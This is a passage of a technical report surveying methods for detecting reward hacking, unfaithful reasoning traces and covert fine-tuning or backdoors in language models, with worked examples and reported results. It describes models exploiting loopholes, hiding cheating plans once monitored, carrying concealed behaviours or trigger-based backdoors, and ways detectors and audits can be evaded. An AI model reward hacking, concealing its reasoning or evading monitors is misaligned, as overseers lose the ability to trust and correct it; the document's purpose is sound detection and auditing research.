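Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, introduced a test called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, where AUC means the area under a curve). It scores one response at a time:

1. Cut the trace after a certain percentage of its length.
2. Add text that ends the reasoning and opens the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Sample several answers and record the share that earn the reward.
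4. Repeat this at other percentages, plot the shares against the percentages, and compute the area under the curve.
5. Flag the response if its area is larger than the average for the same model before RL.

Here are two made-up responses, with cuts at five points.

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, honest response | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.40 |
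| Pass rate, hacked response | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.825 |

The cuts are a quarter of the trace apart, so the area is a quarter of the sum of the pass rates, with the first and last counted at half weight. For the honest response, that is 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.40. For the hacked one, it is 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.825. Both responses end with a rewarded answer, but the hacked one already passes 80% of the time when cut a quarter of the way through.

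To test the method, the researchers used RL to train several small Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model on tasks with planted loopholes.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number | any negative answer earns the reward |
| Code | a full solution, with an instruction not to use it | any program containing the word "else" earns the reward |

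The TRACE paper compares its method with language models that read the reasoning trace and judge whether it shows hacking. It reports a gain of over 65% against a 72-billion-parameter monitor on mathematics, and over 30% against a 32-billion-parameter monitor on code. In these comparisons, the hacked responses came from models trained with a loophole and the honest ones from models trained without it, so TRACE may partly have been detecting which model wrote the response.

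A second experiment avoids this problem by testing a single model, trained with leaked answers, on prompts with and without leaks. TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 on mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. On code it reached 0.6, compared with less than 0.1. The code result is less impressive than it sounds, because flagging every response would score 0.67 if half of them were hacks. In general, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2p ÷ (1 + p), where p is the share of responses that are hacks.

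Trace length changed in much the same way during training whether or not the model was hacking, so a word count would not have revealed the hacking in these experiments. A dependence measure clearly provided information here that length did not.

#### What a premise graph would have shown

In one problem, the model had to count the irregular triangles formed by the corners of a cube, and the prompt leaked the answer, 24. In its trace, the model calculated 16 − 36 = −20, called that clearly incorrect, and then gave 24 as the correct count. A careful annotator would find no premises for the 24, so a premise graph would probably expose this hack.

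Analysing the dependency structure would work less well for the loophole that rewarded any negative answer. Some models worked through the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result, so every edge in the derivation would look right except the last. TRACE caught these responses because the models also gave negative answers when the researchers cut their traces early. Those early answers already earned the reward, even though the models had not necessarily settled on a particular value.

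TRACE can't score a response that has no reasoning trace. The smallest Qwen model learned to exploit the "else" loophole without writing any reasoning, so it had to be left out of that comparison.

### Easy problems

A capable model asked for 7 × 8 will answer 56 without any of its trace, so the area under its curve will be 1. An easy problem therefore looks like a hack by this measure. TRACE's threshold doesn't fully solve this, because it is a single average over problems of different difficulty.

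An experimenter can distinguish reward hacking from easily solving a problem by changing the loophole and keeping the problem the same. If the prompt leaks the correct answer, the experimenter replaces it with a wrong one. A model that can easily solve the problem still gets it right, while one that was copying now fails. If the loophole is in the reward, the experimenter re-marks the same answer with a corrected checker. Wang, Joshi and colleagues used these tests to decide which responses counted as hacks.

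The engineers have a harder task because they don't know what the loophole is. They could compute the area for the old version on the same problem to see whether it was already easy. But if training has made the new version better at mathematics without reward hacking, problems that used to need a full trace may now need half of one. They could also cut the prompt down to the question alone and change its numbers. If the area is large for the original prompt and small for the rewritten one, something in the original probably revealed the answer.

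Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that models trained on them relied less on their reasoning traces, probably because the models could guess from the options. The researchers also note that if a model hacks before training, the threshold starts too high and the test becomes less sensitive.

The TRACE paper suggests that the method could help find unknown loopholes. In its test, a language model compared two clusters of responses, sorted by area, and correctly identified the leaked ID numbers. However, the model's instructions said that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so the test is weak evidence that the method can find a loophole nobody suspects.

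### Early commitment to an answer

TRACE needs to know which answers earn the reward, and an outside evaluator may not. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, measure how firmly the model has committed to an answer, whether or not the answer is right. After each step, they make the model begin its answer and look at the probabilities it gives to every possible first token. They compute

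confidence = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. This is the entropy with its sign reversed, so it is highest, at zero, when the model is certain. A model that gives one token 97% and another 3% has a confidence of −0.13 (with natural logarithms), while one that spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens has −2.30. The detector, ConfLens, then takes the area under the confidence curve, much as TRACE does with pass rates.

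They tested it on three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Some prompts said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value, and others had the answer hidden in them. In a third setting, the reward had a loophole, such as accepting any multiple of 5. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response, so guessing gives 0.5.

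| Setting | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| Mathematics, hidden answer | 0.923 | 0.874 |
| Mathematics, faulty reward | 0.941 | 0.928 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.601 | 0.637 |
| Code, hidden answer | 0.708 | 0.774 |
| Code, faulty reward | 0.759 | 0.773 |

The two methods are about equally good on mathematics, and ConfLens is somewhat better on code and about 15 times as fast. Both do worse on code than on mathematics, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to code's longer answers. Longer answers would especially affect a measure based only on the first token.

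Other ways of measuring confidence were unreliable. Tracking the probability of the correct answer worked well when the answer had leaked. With the faulty reward on mathematics, however, its AUROC was 0.100, far worse than guessing, because the loophole led the model towards wrong answers. Asking the model whether its answer would pass the check gave an AUROC between 0.283 and 0.467 on mathematics, so the model tended to report less confidence when it was taking a shortcut.

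### Shortcuts on science benchmarks

Models also take shortcuts when nobody has planted a loophole. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined models' solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems for ones that replaced the step a problem was meant to test with guessing, searching or checking a remembered answer. A panel of three language models, calibrated on experts' labels, flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The last two figures fall to 16.1% and 26.3% if they include only the newest version tested from each model family.

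Shortcuts inflated every model's score. The panel flagged 8.2% of the answers marked correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 11.0% for Kimi-K3, 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much older model included as a weak reference.

On 293 solutions with expert labels, the panel that produced these rates missed 40 of the 103 hacks and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false flags, but at these error rates the panel overcounts hacks when they make up less than about 30% of solutions. Its error rates must also vary with the problems, since it flagged only 2.2% of all the easy solutions. The rise with difficulty is probably real, but the exact rates for the better models could be too high or too low.

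Only some of these shortcuts fit the structural prediction. In 60% of the flagged chemistry solutions, the model guessed an answer, often from memory, and then checked that it was consistent with the question. TRACE should detect this because the model has its answer early. But in one mathematics problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested the numbers around it until a set of primes matched. The judges counted this as a shortcut because it bypassed the number theory the problem was meant to test. A truncation test would probably class the response as honest, though, because the answer depended on the search and appeared only at the end of it.

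Honest traces look most like hacks on easy problems, but real shortcuts are most common on hard ones. An average over both could therefore hide a rise in shortcuts on hard problems if the update also changed how the model handled easy ones.

### Detectors that use the model's internals

With the weights, an investigator can look for hacking in the model's internal computation. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, use gradients. A gradient is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make a given text more likely. (Their fingerprints describe individual responses, unlike the fingerprints in the rest of this report, which identify models.)

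The method adds a small set of trainable weights to each of the five layers that change the hidden states most. For each response, it computes the gradient of the trace with respect to those weights and compresses it into a shorter list of numbers. It then sorts the responses into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for an expert, inspects the 16 most typical responses in each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacks. A response's score depends on its distance from each cluster's centre.

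The gradient method was clearly more accurate than TRACE in the experiments. On code with leaked solutions, its F1 was about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE and about 0.1 for a language model that read the traces. On multiple-choice logic problems, the scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. On mathematics, the gradient method also detected hacks reliably before hacking became dominant, when TRACE scored at most 0.53 and the trace-reading model at most 0.43.

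The method's accuracy fell once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering favours groups of similar size. By then, flagging every response would score about 0.95, so the failure matters little to a developer who watches training from the start, but more to an auditor who receives only the finished model.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's hidden states as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two copies' features apart at each token, and averaged its outputs over the tokens to score the whole response.

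They tested this on further copies whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples, using GPT-4o's judgement of the answers as the standard. F1 ranged from 0.760 to 0.946 for Llama, from 0.862 to 0.897 for Qwen and from 0.868 to 0.907 for Falcon. The ordinary and hacking examples came from different datasets, so the classifier may have learned some differences in subject or style as well as in honesty.

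Hacking may not always show early in the reasoning. In Llama the signal was strongest near the start and then faded, but in Qwen it grew towards the end, so reading only the first quarter of each trace isn't enough. This doesn't contradict the TRACE results, because the signal measures resemblance to a hacking model, not commitment to an answer.

In the table, the first three scores come from the same experiments and are comparable with one another. The last two are not.

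| Detector | Access needed | Needed in advance | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads traces | raw trace | a description of hacking | F1 about 0.1 on code, 0.4 on logic |
| TRACE | ability to restart the model mid-trace | the reward used in training | F1 about 0.6 on both |
| Gradient fingerprints | weights | labels for 32 typical responses | F1 about 0.8 on both |
| ConfLens | next-token probabilities at chosen points in the trace | labelled examples to set a threshold | AUROC 0.64 to 0.93 for one model |
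| Sparse autoencoder | hidden states | one copy trained to hack and one trained not to | F1 0.76 to 0.95 on mixed training data |

A customer who sees only summaries cannot use any of these detectors. An outsider who has the raw traces but no control over the model can use only the first, which performed worst.

### Unused steps in honest traces

The structural prediction treats an unused step as a sign of cheating, but honest traces are full of them. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step affects the final answer. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer at once, and recorded how far the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier numbers altered too, and averaged the sizes of the two effects:

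score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

The second measurement detects backup steps. In the pens trace, step 5 confirms a result that step 3 already reached. Altering step 5 might lower the probability of 8 only from 0.95 to 0.94 when step 3 is intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 when step 3 is wrong. The score would then be ½ × (0.01 + 0.40) = 0.205, so step 5 matters.

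Even with this allowance, many steps had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On ordinary problems from the MATH benchmark, without planted hints, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but they also included some passages in which the model appeared to check its work.

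In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the probability of the correct answer from the hidden states of nine models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they checked whether the model had internally committed to that answer and whether the trace had stated it. Internal commitment and the trace matched on only 61.9% of steps. Of the roughly 168,000 mismatches they classified, 58.0% were steps where the model kept writing after its internal answer had stopped changing. Replacing the text of these steps with unrelated text left accuracy essentially unchanged.

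In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step at a time, removed everything after it, and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct answer fell. The effect peaked 70–85% of the way through the trace, and later steps added little or reduced confidence. On short grade-school problems, the peak came at step 5 of 6, so the decline after it may mean only that the last line repeated the result.

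The study's most troubling case is Gemma 2 9B, which answered 99% of a set of true-or-false logic questions correctly. It became more confident in the correct answer when its reasoning was corrupted. It had no loophole to exploit, yet its answers did not appear to rely on its reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, the Llama and DeepSeek models in the study relied heavily on their reasoning. The study used only 100 examples per task and models from 2024, so it is better evidence that such cases exist than of how common they are.

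#### The baseline this requires

A fixed threshold can't work with numbers like these. If the engineers flagged any model in which a third of the steps had no effect, they would flag Kimi-K2.6 for its normal work on MATH. They need to know how many such steps the model's old version writes on the same problems.

They also need to know how much that number changes after an update that doesn't teach reward hacking. The study by Li, Yang and colleagues includes Qwen2.5-32B and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the match between internal and written answers was 89.7% for the original and 23.1% for the distilled version. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, it was 78.3% for the original and 89.0% for the distilled version. Distillation is a much larger change than a typical update, but the example shows that training without a planted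 loophole can produce very large shifts, in opposite directions on different benchmarks.

Training for efficiency can have the reverse effect. Zhao's group removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from 300 traces and fine-tuned a Nemotron model on the rest. The model's average trace on MATH shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper reports a 66% reduction, but its figures show that about 67% of the tokens remained.) A supplier could use this method to make a model's traces look more honest while the model was learning to exploit a loophole.

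In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted an answer-revealing sentence at different points in otherwise unchanged traces. A measure based on truncating the trace ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, depending only on where the sentence was. An update that taught the model to open with a tentative answer could therefore raise its TRACE scores without changing how it solves problems.

The engineers should compare the new version's traces with the old version's and, if they can, with those of an earlier update whose training is known. They should compare correct responses only with other correct responses, because hacks that earn a reward often look correct, and group the problems by how often the old version solved them. If early answers became more common on problems the old version rarely solved, without a matching rise when the prompt contained no possible leak, that would be much better evidence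 of hacking than a high overall average.

### When training targets the trace

All these tests become less reliable if the developer trains the model on what they measure. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) demonstrated this early on. OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a reasoning model that had to make failing software tests pass. The model often wrote openly that it planned to cheat, and the monitor caught it. OpenAI then lowered the reward whenever the monitor found such a plan. The model cheated somewhat less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the model no longer wrote its plans down.

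OpenAI therefore recommended against strong pressure of this kind on the written reasoning of frontier models. If the engineers see fewer open references to shortcuts after an update, they shouldn't conclude from that alone that the model is taking fewer shortcuts.

Penalising the structure of a trace instead of its wording may not avoid the problem. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that a model penalised for high TRACE scores would learn to hack in a way that shows only when the trace is complete. They didn't test this, but Yu, Chen and colleagues ran experiments that were close to such a test. They trained Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle, rewarding correct answers and, in some runs, also rewarding traces that the answer depended on.

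Two of the extra rewards used truncation and were higher when removing steps changed the model's answer or made it less likely, which is nearly the same as penalising a high TRACE score. A model can earn such a reward through reasoning that its answer depends on, but also by writing so little useful reasoning that its answer is unstable. The results suggest that the model did the latter.

| Reward | Informative steps | Average tokens | Hints acknowledged |
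|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 52% | 1,890 | 18.8% |
| Plus truncation (early answering) | 41% | 350 | 4.8% |
| Plus truncation (causal importance) | 31% | 316 | 10.7% |
| Plus shuffling (CRoS) | 54% | 1,762 | 34.0% |

A language model judged which steps were informative. The last column shows how often a hint's influence on the answer was disclosed in the trace, counting only cases where adding the hint changed the answer. Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles was 34.2% with either truncation reward, compared with 41.8% after training on correct answers alone and 37.0% before any training. A reward intended to strengthen the link between reasoning and answer made the traces less useful for detecting shortcuts.

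Another reward gave the model a higher score when mistakes inserted into its trace changed its answer. Exploration fell from 80% of steps to 31% on a number puzzle, and the share of traces with self-correction fell from 18% to 12%. Self-correction protects the answer from errors in the trace, so this reward discouraged it.

The researchers' own method, CRoS, keeps every step and shuffles the order. Its score is

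F = ℓ(original trace) − average ℓ(shuffled traces)

where ℓ is the average log probability per token that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to the final answer. If ℓ is −0.1 for the original and −0.7 and −0.9 for two shuffled versions, F is 0.7. The idea is close to the one behind dependency graphs, since the order of steps should matter more when later steps build on earlier ones. It avoided the collapse in length, and the model acknowledged hints about 1.8 times as often as after training on correct answers alone.

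But training with CRoS also made the model more likely to go along with a hint, with a sycophancy score of 0.218 against 0.139 for training on correct answers alone, and less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. The main comparison covers only one small model, and the group that designed CRoS ran the tests. The comparison shows that the choice of measure matters a great deal, but it doesn't rule out that a model could learn to game CRoS after longer training.

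The safest measure for the engineers is one that the supplier hasn't trained on. If a supplier uses a published truncation score as a reward, its model could easily pass an audit that uses the same score. In this case the side effects would probably reveal the training, because a fall from 1,890 tokens to 350 would show up in even a simple word count. A milder reward, or one combined with a target length, might leave fewer signs.

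### Hacked responses and models trained to hack

Detecting a hacked response doesn't show that training taught the model to hack. Zhang's group gave the professor's hint to models with no extra training, and some still followed it and wrote a misleading derivation. The shortcuts on science benchmarks also appeared when models answered neutral prompts. The strictest of several prompts discouraging shortcuts cut the flagged share from 22.3% to 6.9% without any training.

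Comparing versions can reveal a change in the share of flagged solutions, but we can't tell the cause from that share alone. Ren and colleagues tested successive releases on the same set of problems. The share fell from 43.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8. The rise could come from a reward that favoured shortcuts. It could also come from a loss of ability, since Opus 4.8 scored lower and models tend to take more shortcuts when they are stuck.

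Conversely, a model trained to hack may behave normally when it has nothing to exploit. The engineers should therefore plant loopholes and test both versions with and without them. Suppose the average TRACE areas are as follows.

| | No planted loophole | Planted loophole | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| New version | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Even without a loophole, the new version settles its answers 0.10 earlier than the old one, which may just mean that it has become better at these problems. The planted loophole adds 0.25 for the new version but only 0.05 for the old one. That difference of 0.20 suggests that the update made the model more inclined to exploit loopholes. This design works only for loopholes similar to those the engineers planted. It also can't show that the supplier meant to teach the behaviour, because models in these studies learned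 it from ordinary RL with a flawed prompt or reward.

Given enough traces, a mediocre detector can reveal a change in how often a model hacks, even if no single flag can be trusted. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hacked responses and 10% of honest ones, and the update raises the true rate of hacking from 1% to 5%. The share of flagged responses rises from 10.7% to 13.5%. Detecting that rise 80% of the time takes about 2,100 responses from each version, with one response per problem, according to the sample-size formula from the previous section. Only about 30% of the responses flagged in the new version would be real hacks.

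As with annotation errors, a detector that treats the two versions differently could also produce this result. If it flagged 13% of the new version's honest responses instead of 10%, the flagged share would rise to 13.7% with no additional hacking. The engineers can estimate the false-flag rate for each version using prompts they are confident contain no loophole.

Small changes early in training may be the hardest to detect. The research group EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on coding solutions that exploited flaws in the checking program, and saved checkpoints during training. At an early checkpoint, the model exploited the checker in about 0.5% of attempts, and 62.5% of the successful exploits came from traces containing no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, the exploit rate was 6.6%, and only 16.7% of the successful exploits came from traces without such words.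 In the rest, the first such word typically appeared 41% of the way through the trace. The early exploits looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to produce exploitative code, while the later ones looked deliberate.

The model in that experiment learned from examples instead of rewards, so RL might differ. But if RL is similar, traces would show little sign of hacking while the behaviour was still rare. The turn to exploitation at 41% also suggests that a deliberate hack can begin well into a trace, after the point where someone testing early answers would expect the model to have settled.

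EleutherAI also tried to predict which exploits a model would eventually learn. It started the model's reasoning with a few words that led towards an exploit, then estimated how likely the model was to write those words itself and go on to cheat. The trend in these estimates over the first few checkpoints ranked every exploit that later became common above every one that didn't. This was an easy test, since it mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other material. The method is still relevant to developers with checkpoints, who need to know whether training is moving a model towards hacking before there are many hacked responses to find.

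## Recognising covert fine-tuning and tampering

Even if the engineers find no reward hacking, they may still suspect that someone changed the model or its traces without telling them. Training the model on a competitor's traces should affect how it reasons on almost every problem. Training the model to favour one vendor's invoices might affect only its reasoning on questions about that vendor. If an intermediary cuts lines from the traces after the model writes them, the model is unchanged and the only evidence is in the text. The engineers therefore need a different test for each suspicion.

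### Fine-tuning on another model's traces

A distilled student picks up its teacher's reasoning habits in a weaker form, but those habits are poor evidence of which teacher it had. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Reasoning Distillation Provenance Tracing to look for the teacher's influence one sentence at a time.

The distilled model first writes a trace on a new problem. The researchers then feed this trace to the distilled model, the teacher and the student's original version, and record how likely each model finds every sentence. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities:

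p(sentence) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 give the sentence a probability of 0.65. The mean keeps long sentences from looking unlikely just because they are long. Here are four made-up sentences and their classes.

| Sentence | Original student | Teacher | Distilled model | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups. | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | shared |
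| Wait, does the price cover three pens? | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | teacher |
| The answer is 8 dollars. | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.65 | student |
| Let me try another way. | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 | boosted |

A sentence is "shared" if all three probabilities are within 0.1 of one another. Otherwise, its class depends on a second threshold, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.2. The sentence counts as the teacher's if the teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by more than this threshold, and as the student's if the reverse is true. The remaining sentences are "boosted": the teacher and the original student found them about equally likely, and distillation changed their probability, usually upwards.

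Liu and colleagues applied this to two students of DeepSeek-R1 models (7 and 8 billion parameters) and to LIMO-v2 (32 billion parameters), which had several teachers. They tested the models on the 2024 AIME and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the traces on average. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start, where the models analysed the question and planned. In the two smaller models, they were also more common in correct answers.

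The researchers tested whether the method could identify an unknown teacher by taking a student of DeepSeek-R1 and trying both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b as the candidate. With gpt-oss-120b, the method attributed few sentences to the teacher and relatively many to the student. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one student and two candidates, and it included no model that had learned to reason without a teacher. A model trained by RL alone might also write many sentences to which DeepSeek-R1 assigns a higher probability than the original student does. The engineers would need several such models as controls to estimate a false-alarm rate. They would also have to fix the second threshold in advance, because the researchers chose it separately for each model and task.

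Long traces need particular care. After about 4,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote almost nothing but teacher sentences. The researchers attribute this to the original version's context limit of about 4,000 tokens. Beyond that limit, almost any competent candidate model would probably assign the text a higher probability than the original student does, and so look like the teacher.

The results also suggest why dependency graphs are weak evidence of which model was the teacher. Boosted sentences contained more checking and more changes of direction than shared or student sentences. Some of the extra checks and branches in a distilled model's graphs therefore come from behaviours the student already had, and another teacher might have strengthened the same behaviours.

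Provenance tracing needs token probabilities for supplied text from all three models. If the teacher is a closed model, only its owner can get its probabilities. Just distinguishing teacher sentences from student sentences requires probabilities from only the teacher and the original student. Liu and colleagues use this simpler version to select training data. In principle, an owner could apply it to raw traces from a competitor's service, but would still have to know which model the competitor started from.

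#### Marking the teacher's outputs in advance

A teacher's owner can make the test much simpler by preparing for it. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a secret key to pick a "green" set of tokens at each point in the text, and make the teacher slightly more likely to choose them. A student that trains on this text picks up some of the same preference. To test a suspect, the owner measures its average probability of choosing a green token, g, over n different contexts. If green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary and g is above γ, then

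p-value = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With γ at 0.5 and g at 0.52, the p-value is 0.45 for 1,000 contexts and 0.0003 for 10,000. If the suspect model's weights are closed, the owner can sample one token per context instead of reading the model's probabilities.

Stronger marking is easier to detect but makes the teacher's outputs worse. The method limits this loss of quality by favouring green tokens that are already likely under a proxy for the student model. At the same teacher accuracy on grade-school mathematics, it gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an older marking method.

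Unlike provenance tracing, this test has a known false-alarm rate, but it works only if the owner marked the outputs before the supplier copied them. A positive result doesn't show intent, because the supplier could have collected marked text from the web without knowing where it came from.

### Narrow fine-tuning

Some training changes a model's behaviour on only a few topics. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Another is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned from example conversations, half of which were ordinary chats included to keep behaviour normal on most prompts. Mathematics problems would probably reveal nothing about either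 behaviour. A backdoor with a trigger phrase is hard to detect for the same reason.

Averaging over all prompts can hide a narrow change, so finding the affected topic helps far more than collecting extra traces. As a rough example, suppose an update raises the probability that a check follows a calculation by 0.30, but only on 1 prompt in 100. The average rise is 0.003, and under the earlier sample-size formula and its assumed variances, the engineers would need roughly 30,000 prompts to detect it. If they could choose prompts so that one in five touched the affected topic, the average rise would be 0.06 and about 100 prompts would be enough.

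#### How often auditing agents succeed

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model, the target, by questioning it and using tools. In *AuditBench*, the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and a second model judged whether any of them described the target's hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which made the target complete many varied fragments of text, raised this to 58.0%.

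Success depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. The hardest models had learned from conversations and then received training that penalised confessions. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Every target had a hidden behaviour and the agent's task was to name it, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would flag an unaltered model.

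In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured false alarms. They fine-tuned OpenAI models with eight known attacks and five harmless datasets. Claude Sonnet 4 then audited each model 20 times, comparing it with its version before fine-tuning, and gave it a risk score.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
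|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The data, questions, and a harm test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus a summary of the data and a Python tool | 56.2% |

The agent did badly when it could only question the models because several attacked models looked safe until a prompt contained the right trigger or used a code they had learned. The training data often showed the agent what to try. A supplier that sells fine-tuning has this data, but the engineers in our example don't, so their position is closest to the first row.

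The 1% false-alarm rate is imprecise because each setup included only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single audit. One harmless model's score determines which setup looks best. If the threshold allows no false alarms, the detection rate for the setup with every tool falls from 56.2% to 6.2%, while the setup in the fourth row still detects 45.3%.

Combining audits improved detection. A second-level agent that reviewed ten audits, each using only the data and questions, detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

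#### Choosing prompts near the change

The engineers can start by asking who would gain from a hidden change, and through which of the model's tasks. If the model approves payments, they would write problems about invoices from many vendors.

Auditors can also look for clues in what the model writes. Sheshadri and colleagues had some of the models under audit write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's. The model that flattered Anthropic researchers wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the auditing agent to test how the model treated such users. The agent identified the flattery in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely did so with ordinary chat.

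Once the engineers have a suspicion, they should write prompts in matched pairs. One prompt might ask whether to approve an invoice from the suspected vendor, and the other would ask about an invoice with the same figures from a different vendor. They give both prompts to both versions of the model and compare the graphs. If the new version stops using the figures only for the suspected vendor, a general change in its reasoning can't explain the difference. This method has the same design as the test with planted loopholes, and it works only if the engineers' suspicion is close to the truth.

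### Comparing the models' internals

Engineers who have the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model can search directly for the topic that the fine-tuning affected. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted one model's hidden states from the other's at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences over the texts. They translated the average into words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's hidden states as it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the resulting words included "culinary".

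The researchers tested this on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent that had these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the fine-tuned models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method still worked on a subset of the models when the researchers compared them with a base model from before any chat training, so the engineers may not need the version immediately before the suspected change.

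However, mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the signal. When ordinary text made up half the data, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for roughly identifying the topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A supplier could therefore hide a narrow change by mixing in ordinary training data, and many suppliers would do so anyway to keep the model's general abilities.

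Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, handle such mixtures better by comparing the models' outputs. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. For each token v after a piece of text x, the method computes

Δ(v, x) = new logit − old logit

One method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position and finds which tokens appear on the most lists. About 1,000 texts with 30 positions each are enough. The method found more relevant tokens than the hidden-state method at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data.

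The researchers also tried it on a model that had been given 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then trained to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they include chocolate. The leading tokens, which included "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), related to at least a third of the beliefs. This count is generous, because a general word such as "math" could match one of 52 topics by chance. A word also gives only the topic, so the engineers would still have to work out what the model does with it.

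The method's findings depended on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. Kocher and colleagues describe their method as needing only logits, not internals, but it needs logits for the whole vocabulary, so it can't be used with a service that returns only text or the few most likely tokens.

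Another approach is the crosscoder, which learns one set of features to describe both models' hidden states, so that features specific to one model stand out. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report that earlier crosscoders struggled with narrow fine-tuning. Their revised version isolated features that caused the new behaviour in ten test models, and it matched simpler methods that learn no features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to models with different designs. It recommends using them first to find unknown differences, then confirming those differences with other tests.

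#### What reasoning training changes inside a model

The methods above find topics. Two other studies are more relevant to dependency graphs because they examine what changes inside a model when it learns to reason at length.

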